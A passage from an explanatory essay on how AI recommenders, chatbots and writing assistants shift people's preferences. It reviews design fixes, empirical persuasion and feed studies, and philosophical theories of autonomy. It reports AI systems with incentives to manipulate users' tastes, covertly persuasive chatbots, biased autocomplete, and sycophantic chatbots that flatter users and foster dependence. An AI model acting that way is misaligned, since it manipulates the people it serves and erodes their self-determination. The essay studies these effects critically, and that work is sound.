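A short horizon for each system also doesn't help if the company then copies the systems whose users have changed most. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from users it had changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tested this in the same simulation. Users' tastes drifted more slowly at first but eventually drifted further than they did without the swapping. Swapping had made the recommenders more accurate, and users who saw more of what they liked changed faster.

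### Penalties for shifting preferences

A designer can instead subtract points when a system moves people's preferences away from a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, with simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. Their two baselines were the user's original taste and the taste the user would have developed from random recommendations. The table gives the value of the items users chose over ten steps, as judged by each taste.

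| Recommender | Taste at the time | Original taste | Taste after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company paid by advertisers would notice.

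A company also cannot observe preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them from clicks. When the researchers did this, their model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it overestimated how well the unpenalized one served users' original tastes, scoring its recommendations at 1.28 when the true value was −0.08. Such an error could make a harmful system look acceptable.

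Choosing the baseline is harder still. If the baseline is the person's original taste, the penalty discourages all change, including change people welcome. Random recommendations are not neutral either, since they also caused some drift in a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the total distance between the preferences people develop with a system and those they would develop under a baseline policy, and notes that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of development. Even with an agreed baseline, the cap treats a new love of chess and a new gambling habit alike if they are equally far from it.

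### Ignoring the path through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive to change preferences without penalizing the change. They score each action as though the user's preferences would follow a default course that the action cannot affect. In the ten-period example, if the default is that taste stays the same, the altering content earns 0.3 in every period, for a total of 3 against the matching policy's 5. Changing the user's taste does not raise the system's calculated score, but if the taste changes for some other reason, the system can respond to the new one.

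They illustrate this with a robot that scores higher if it reaches an ice cream before the ice cream melts. A person blocks the short path, and the robot could push them into a river. If the designer scores every plan as though the person stays on the path, pushing them doesn't raise the robot's score, so it takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

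This method removes the system's incentive to influence users, but the system can still influence them. In the recommender simulation, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning unlikely to go wrong when nothing is deliberately pushing on them. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable, because people hear from many sides. But if the content someone finds most interesting also radicalizes them, a system built only to interest them will still radicalize them.

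The calculation also needs a forecast of how the user's preferences would have developed by default. Beyond a single step, designers cannot use experiments alone to measure the part of an action's effect that doesn't come from changing the user's preferences, so they must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### Rewarding the range of options

The remaining approach rewards a system for what people are able to do, which avoids choosing a standard of preference. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) describes a measure called empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and the future states of their environment. It measures how much the person's choice determines what happens. If someone is equally likely to take any of four actions, and each reliably leads to a different outcome, the mutual information is two bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

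*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete text such as code. The assistant writes the longest continuation that a language model rates as predictable enough, then stops. It handles the routine parts and leaves the design decisions to the programmer, without ever having to guess what the programmer is trying to build.

However, empowerment does not measure what people come to want. After the ten periods, the user of the altering feed can still click on anything that was available at the start. An objective that counts options would therefore show no loss, even if the user will never again choose most of them.

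Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an assistant helps a user on a grid that also contains a bystander. In one, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant learns not to move the box. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal did more harm than one that maximized the user's empowerment, but both left the bystander with fewer options than an assistant that acted at random did. Outside a simulation, an assistant that reserved every free appointment at a clinic in case its user wanted one would leave other patients with fewer options.

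## How much AI systems have been measured to change people

In a simulation, the programmer decides how easily a recommender can shift users' tastes. Real people may be harder to influence, and researchers have now tested chatbots, feeds and writing assistants on thousands of them. The researchers usually report results in percentage points or standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a population to about the 54th percentile.

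Whether the change lasts also matters. If a person's opinion returns to what it was within weeks, the system has influenced them but not reshaped them. Few of the experiments tested whether changes lasted.

### Persuasion in conversation

The largest measured effects come from conversations in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of a comparison group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

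| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics themselves. They still lost to the AI, mainly because it could write much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

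The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. *Just the Facts* (2026), which describes a chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories, supports part of this explanation. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument, only 5.7 per cent of participants who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5 per cent normally. But cutting the number of claims by about a third made no detectable difference, so persuading people may require some facts, but not as many as an AI can produce.

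Most of the effect on policy opinions later faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

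If the shift in opinion kept shrinking by 60 per cent every month, only about a ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 per cent was left, which suggests that most of the shift fades quickly and a small part hardly fades at all. This reading is tentative because the two experiments used different models and the margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

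Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. After a conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

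*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, so opinion surveys are a poor guide to what people will do.

AI systems have shifted choices between candidates less than views on policy, at least in the United States. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one presidential candidate. Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris's supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people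 and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation, and the persuader went straight to the point. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

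- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion on the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

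The difference may come from how much argument people heard, since the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to bring up the policy, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. The open conversation also came last, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the researchers measured it. Openness itself probably does not explain the difference, since *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect.

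Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into a political argument. That seems right for politics, but it is less reassuring for subjects people raise with chatbots all the time, such as work or relationships, where a slanted system would have many more opportunities to influence them.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026) says more cautiously in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that real influence may be harder to achieve than success in a study. Both are reasonable readings of the evidence, but an effect as small as the one from covert argument would be very hard to notice outside an experiment. Researchers who surveyed two groups once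 would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Measuring the same people before and after would reduce that number, but an election has no comparison group.

### Feeds

A feed can affect what people see every time they open it, unlike a covert chatbot. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 election campaign. They targeted posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

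People who saw about 91 per cent fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. People who saw 23 per cent more became 2.5 degrees colder. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants one day after the trial. The difference in warmth remained, although a survey that soon is weak evidence that it would last.

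Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial, with 9,386 people over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value and one that added news from credible outlets. On average, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which would undo two and a half years of its recent growth in the United States. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy or knowledge of the news.

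The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the change is small. One reason may be that the extension did not work in mobile apps, so participants still saw the platforms' own rankings on their phones. The final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so the trial cannot show whether the effect would outlast them.

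Even so, six months of better ranking did not produce a larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The trials used different rankings and somewhat different measures, but the comparison is some evidence that a feed's effect levels off instead of growing steadily.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X used in 2023. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For instance, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were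 unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take far longer than seven weeks to change.

By contrast, users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed ended up with much the same views as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led new users of the algorithmic feed to follow conservative activists, and people kept following the accounts they had found this way after the algorithm was switched off. After seven weeks with the algorithm, a person's chronological feed contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would have otherwise.

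So a feed can have a lasting influence by changing whom people listen to, even if the effect of each post soon fades. The evidence for persistence comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had been using the algorithmic one, X's default. These groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. A better test would be to switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which the trial did not do for anyone.

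### How strongly a feed selects

Gauthier and colleagues' data also allow an estimate of how strongly the feed selects, with posts as the population. They recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each version of the feed. If the chronological feed represents the posts before selection, the strength of selection is the change in a type's share divided by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the type's share of posts.

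News outlets supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. Their share was 15.4 percentage points lower in the algorithmic feed, so the strength of selection against them was 0.154 ÷ 0.44, or 0.35 standard deviations.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Strength and direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −0.35 |
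| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +0.19 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +0.14 |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | +0.07 |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | +0.02 |

These figures are rough because the algorithm also draws on accounts the user does not follow. Still, most are well above the 0.02 that was enough to transform the ears of maize, and a feed applies its ranking every time someone opens it.

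Favoring some kinds of posts does not necessarily change readers in the same direction, and how strongly those posts are favored is a poor guide to how much readers will change. The algorithm cut the share of news posts by more than half, but seven weeks of using it had no detectable effect on whether people followed news outlets. A much weaker preference for conservative content came with a measurable shift in opinion.

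### Writing and judgement

A writing assistant can change its users' opinions even though they think of it as a tool. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that participants' attitudes moved towards the position supported by the autocomplete suggestions they saw. The topics included the death penalty and standardized testing in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

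*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This is an eighth of the scale, about the same proportion as the AI's effect of 13 points out of 100 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It is also much larger than the effect of eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot, probably because everyone in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the issue.

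Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. It attributes this to people effectively writing the biased views themselves, which can alter what they believe. But according to Particle.news, attitudes also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text.

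*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this better. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the opinionated assistant had already shaped which ideas they considered. Even when people reject a suggestion, they have spent time on it that they might have spent on a thought of their own.

Slanted summaries of search results can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the slant of the summary they saw. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle. As in the autocomplete experiments, these measurements do not show whether the new views lasted.

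AI can also bias simpler judgements. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a slightly biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

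*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether an AI's influence continues after people stop using it. People sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis with the help of a system that made a consistent type of error. When they later worked without it, they kept making the same type of error. This is a stronger sign of reshaping than people changing an answer because the AI advised it, but an error that carries over from one part of an experiment to the next may not last through months of practice with accurate feedback.

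### Flattery, advice and reliance

Most of these experiments deliberately slanted the system, but systems can also learn to flatter from ordinary training on users' approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to take steps to resolve it. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

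Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that rewards its chatbot for return visits could therefore reward flattery unintentionally. But this evidence covers only what people said they would do, so it is uncertain whether they would have kept coming back for months.

*Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, but this cannot show that AI made people more dependent. People already inclined to hand over decisions may have been more pleased when an assistant made them.

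People can also act on an AI's advice without learning much from it. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budget, and the AI generally told them to spend less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected both their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

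That could be useful, since many people know prices are rising but not what to do about it. It could also leave them needing to ask again next time. Following an AI's advice is not in itself a loss of agency, just as following a doctor's is not. To find out whether it becomes one, researchers would have to test how well people decide without the AI after long-term use.

### Adding up or washing out

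The change of 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks on X was faster than the change per generation in the Siberian foxes, but the two are not directly comparable, because each generation of foxes built on the previous one's gains, whereas a changed opinion can fade. The trials also measured only change within individuals, which is the transmission term of the Price equation, and not whether people with the favoured opinions attracted more imitators.

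Whether small effects accumulate depends on how much of each one is permanent. Suppose a system pushes an opinion by 1 point every month, and 60 per cent of the accumulated shift fades before the next push. The total levels off at about 1.7 points. Now suppose a tenth of each push is permanent and the rest fades at the same rate. After three months, the total is 1.6 points in the first case and 1.7 in the second. After a year, the totals are 1.7 and 2.7, and only the second is still growing. Researchers could not distinguish these cases with a trial that lasts a few weeks.

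Even permanent effects could cancel out if different systems pushed people in different directions, and the evidence suggests that people can move either way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

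Gender stereotypes also shifted in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, where AI-written character descriptions that fitted the stereotypes strengthened them in people's choices, and descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed them.

The direction in which an AI system moves people therefore depends largely on whoever designs or instructs it, and that person can change the direction. AI is most likely to move people in the same direction when many of them use the same system, or when rival companies reward the same response, as they might with flattery.

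The experiments are also poorly suited to finding effects that all such systems share. Velez and colleagues compared their covert chatbot with an ordinary chatbot, Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison group talked to ChatGPT, and Stray and colleagues compared their rankings with the platforms' own. If using any chatbot made people less inclined to work through a problem alone, both groups in a chatbot trial would change equally and the measured effect would be zero. Detecting that change would require a comparison group that had never used such systems. Asking current users to stop for a few weeks might not be enough, because turning a system off does not necessarily undo what it has already changed, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

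## Self-determination: which changes of preference a person can call their own

Teachers, friends and novels change what people want, sometimes far more than the feeds and chatbots in these experiments did. Few people object to a good teacher's influence, so a change isn't wrong just because it is large. Premise 5 of the argument concerns changes that bypass people's ability to govern their own development, and philosophers disagree about which changes do that. Four cases help compare their answers.

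- **A pupil.** Her teachers make her read difficult novels and encourage her to argue about them. She complains at first, but by eighteen she loves reading.
- **A servant.** He has worked since boyhood for a kind master who could dismiss or punish him at will. He wants no other life.
- **A viewer.** She uses a video feed that maximizes viewing time. Over two years, her mild interest in exercise becomes a passion for bodybuilding, and she is glad of it.
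- **A bred creature.** It is as intelligent as a human being, and people bred its ancestors for hundreds of generations to enjoy serving them. It does enjoy it.

### Endorsing one's own desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a desire. For example, a therapist who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Someone who also wants a particular desire to move them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He thinks only creatures with such volitions are persons.

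Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict fights it and loses. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. In his view, the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. But his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him even if he had wanted it not to.

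The pupil, the servant, the viewer and the bred creature all approve of what they want, so by Frankfurt's standard they all act freely. If breeding made the creature's desire to serve irresistible, the creature is in the same position as his willing addict. It makes no difference to Frankfurt that someone else arranged this. In a footnote, he imagines that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug.

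Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection, that someone could satisfy Frankfurt's conditions because of recent brainwashing. Marilyn Friedman's version, which Colburn (2011) discusses in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, is closer to ordinary life. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of this reluctance. If higher-order desires determine which desires are truly a person's own, her obedience is her own and her reluctance isn't. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and questioned the ideal of obedience. Upbringing can produce a person's approval of a desire just as easily as it produces the desire.

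### Looking back at how a desire arose

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, therefore asks how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, this lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

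This works fairly well for the viewer. The passion is her own if she would not have objected at the time, had she been able to read a log of everything the feed showed her and why, and if compulsive viewing had not left her unable to think about it.

It works less well for the pupil, who did resist. A later version of Christman's test asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on its history now. The pupil passes this version, but the person judging the process is now its product. The bred creature could study the breeding records and approve of every generation, using values the breeding gave it. Christman raises the same problem against theories that require only a coherent set of desires, since manipulation can make an entire life coherent. The condition about self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but breeders who can choose the values a creature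 reflects with do not need to inhibit its reflection.

### Values that someone else put there

Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns Beth, whose values change through covert manipulation. In the version in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth is surprised that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons, stays at home and offends her friends. Many people judge that she is not to blame. Mele also describes Pat, a mediocre father who spends years turning himself into a devoted one. Pat used his capacity to control his own mental life, whereas the manipulation bypassed Beth's.

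The viewer falls somewhere between them. No single video reversed her values, and each gave her something to think about. Mele also describes a milder case in which a manipulator gives a man called Carl an extra urge to eat a snack about once a day, and Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on where the urge came from. But two years of small urges in the same direction might add up to something more like Beth's case.

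The bred creature resembles Ernie, another of Mele's characters. In *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), a being called Diana, who knows the complete state of her universe and its laws, designs Ernie's zygote to ensure that he will perform a particular action 30 years later. She bypasses none of his capacities, because he did not exist before the zygote. If he is still not responsible for the action, it is hard to explain how anyone could be responsible in a deterministic universe, where ordinary zygotes also lead to fixed results.

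Most of this debate is about blame, which is separate from self-determination. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible for their actions, but accepts that manipulators wrong the people they manipulate. So we could hold the bred creature responsible for what it does and still object to what its breeders did.

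### Sour grapes and character planning

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls this an adaptive preference, one that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people recognize the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit, as Stoics and Buddhists do on principle.

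Elster had trouble saying exactly where the difference lies. Colburn proposes that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden. An unconscious origin is not enough, Colburn points out, because hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, people leave wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the frames, they either find another reason to want it or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

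Two servants could be equally content. One believes that service is the noblest life, but only because he has never had an alternative. The other saw that he could not leave and deliberately learned to take pride in his work. On Colburn's account, the second servant's contentment can be his own, although his situation may still be unjust.

A notice saying that the feed ranks videos by viewing time would not settle whether the viewer's passion for the sport is her own. Suppose the feed kept her watching by showing her videos that made her ashamed of her body, and she believes that she simply enjoys the sport. The answer depends on whether her passion would survive learning how the feed kept her watching. General warnings may do little, since people in the autocomplete experiments shifted their views even after a warning about bias.

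Character planning is too demanding to be the standard for every acceptable change. Elster came to think that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about it, and he considers it hubris to believe that people can be masters of their own souls. Some states, such as the naturalness Stendhal wanted, are impossible to reach by aiming at them.

### Another's unchecked power

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) looks at who has power over a choice instead of how the chooser's desires arose. He defends the view that people are free when they are not subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. He uses Isaiah Berlin's argument that freedom can't mean getting what you want, because a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Having every option available isn't enough either if someone else can remove any of them at will. IEET's *Freedom*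 calls the reasoning behind this second point the ingratiation argument: if freedom were only the absence of interference, a servant could free himself by charming his master.

The servant is therefore unfree, however kind his master and however happy he is. In Pettit (2026), *Domination and Subordination*, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it, for example by manipulating how someone sees it. A company that can secretly change what the viewer sees may have that kind of power over her, even if she never notices. But Pettit requires the dominating party to know about its power, so a company unaware that its feed could manipulate people would not dominate them in that way. It would begin to do so when its researchers measured the effect, unless something constrained its use of that power. The knowledge requirement seems to reward ignorance, which is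 a good reason not to rely on Pettit's account alone.

Pettit contrasts his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who objects to some people standing below others in a hierarchy. Kolodny's objection applies only to relations between individual people, so it fits the servant and his master better than the viewer and a company.

Pettit's account also barely applies to the bred creature once its breeders are gone. If nobody has power over the creature any longer, nobody dominates it, even though it still wants what its breeders chose for it to want.

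Relational accounts of autonomy start from people's dependence on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that autonomy is a bad ideal because it overlooks relationships, but says most philosophers of autonomy consider the two compatible. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* describes feminist writers who want to keep the protection of personal choice while treating people as bound by their bodies, society and history. Some relational theorists, including Marina Oshana, go further and hold that autonomy requires certain social conditions, so a person under another's control lacks it even if they chose that position. Against such views, Christman argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way.

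| Test | Pupil | Servant | Viewer | Bred creature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| History (Christman, later version) | Passes | Passes unless his upbringing stopped him reflecting | Passes if the log would not alienate her | Probably passes |
| No bypassing (Mele) | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear | Unclear, since it had no earlier self |
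| No covert influence (Colburn) | Passes | Depends on why he is content | Depends on what kept her watching | Passes if it could know about the breeding |
| No unchecked power (Pettit) | Passes if the school is accountable | Fails | Depends on the checks on the company | Passes once nobody has power over it |
| Social conditions (Oshana) | Passes if she grows into independence | Fails | Probably passes | Fails while others control it |

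### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. On this account, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann leaves open whether legitimacy comes in degrees, and provisionally judges it by how far the person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it.

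Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert he attends with a friend who loves jazz, but he suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully until he loves it too. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of motive a proleptic reason, one based on a value the person only partly grasps so far. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion of jazz at first, but a recommendation system supplies many videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate and Finley's as partly both. Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and the platform may have weakened Finley's ability to stop, but far less than the cult weakened Elsa's.

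The ability to change course cannot be strictly necessary for self-determination. Someone crossing a dangerous rope bridge may be safer if they cannot stop halfway, and some changes of character may be similar. Ammann accepts part of this objection but worries about relying on what an idealized future self would approve, since there may be several such selves and nobody can consult them. Ammann also acknowledges that the self-determination standard does not settle the case of education, because young children cannot determine much of their own upbringing.

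### Objections

One objection is that no one has a self free of outside influence to protect. Christman begins by conceding that nobody is self-made, and Colburn regards the demand for freedom from all influence as a straw man. A more serious version of the objection is that people's standards for judging influence are also products of earlier influence. Leaders have stirred up nationalism, for instance, and employers benefit when people value professional success for its own sake. Nobody can escape all such influence, but people who can still hear criticism and change their minds have some chance of correcting mistakes that earlier influences caused, so it is very important that they keep that ability.

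People whose preferences have been changed may end up happier. In the essay *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, Elster argues that utilitarians who count satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox that thinks them sour. Richard Holton adds, in his preface to the book *Sour Grapes*, that if wants could adapt without limit, such a theory could not guide choice, because every option would satisfy them. These are strong arguments against using satisfied wants as the measure, but they don't refute someone who cares only about pleasure, since the viewer and the bred creature really are enjoying themselves. Premise 6 requires only that self-determination is also worth something, perhaps enough to justify some loss of enjoyment. If bodybuilding has brought the viewer health and friends, those are real gains.

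Protecting people's present preferences could also prevent moral growth. A man who gives up a prejudice after years of friendship with the people he despised has changed in a way his earlier self might have resisted. The philosopher L. A. Paul points out that people facing a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, cannot use their present values to judge what it will be like to have the new ones. Requiring people to approve a change in advance is therefore too strict. The answer is to protect the process by which preferences change instead of the preferences themselves. Ammann asks AI developers neither to cause illegitimate changes nor to prevent legitimate ones. This standard still forbids some changes that would have good results, such as instantly making everyone peaceful at the press of a button.

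The hardest objection to answer is that AI is no worse than parents, markets or states. Daniel Dennett, quoted by The Information Philosopher, points out that educators also design their dealings with us to further their own ends, and asks how to tell good education from propaganda and brainwashing. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* proposes that people have a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which would protect them from every nonrational intervention. This distinguishes argument from drugs, but it is too narrow a test for changes in taste. A pupil may come to love novels mainly by reading them, even though nobody could have argued her into it.

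Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* offers a better way to distinguish them. People can treat someone as a participant in a relationship, who can be blamed and reasoned with, or as a problem to manage. He describes the treatment of children as a compromise that constantly shifts from management towards a full human relationship. The pupil's teachers increasingly had to answer her arguments, but a feed that maximizes viewing time may manage a user the same way at forty as at fourteen.

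That difference need not hold, though. A tutoring system could explain its choices and respond to objections, and some parents never stop managing their children. The same test should therefore apply to human and AI influence alike, and some old forms of advertising and indoctrination would fail it. AI may deserve more scrutiny where one company can change what it rewards for every user at once, since parents influence only their own children.

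### Groups and people not yet born

A group can lose control of its development even if every member is content with their own change. In the earlier example, each reader might approve of switching to headlines, but nobody decided that reading whole articles should almost disappear. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only through its effects on individuals. Those effects are enough to explain the loss here, because no single reader can keep long articles in print. A group governs such a change only if its members can notice it, argue about it and act together. But the group's approval is not sufficient, since the members of a cult may all approve of what it did to Elsa.

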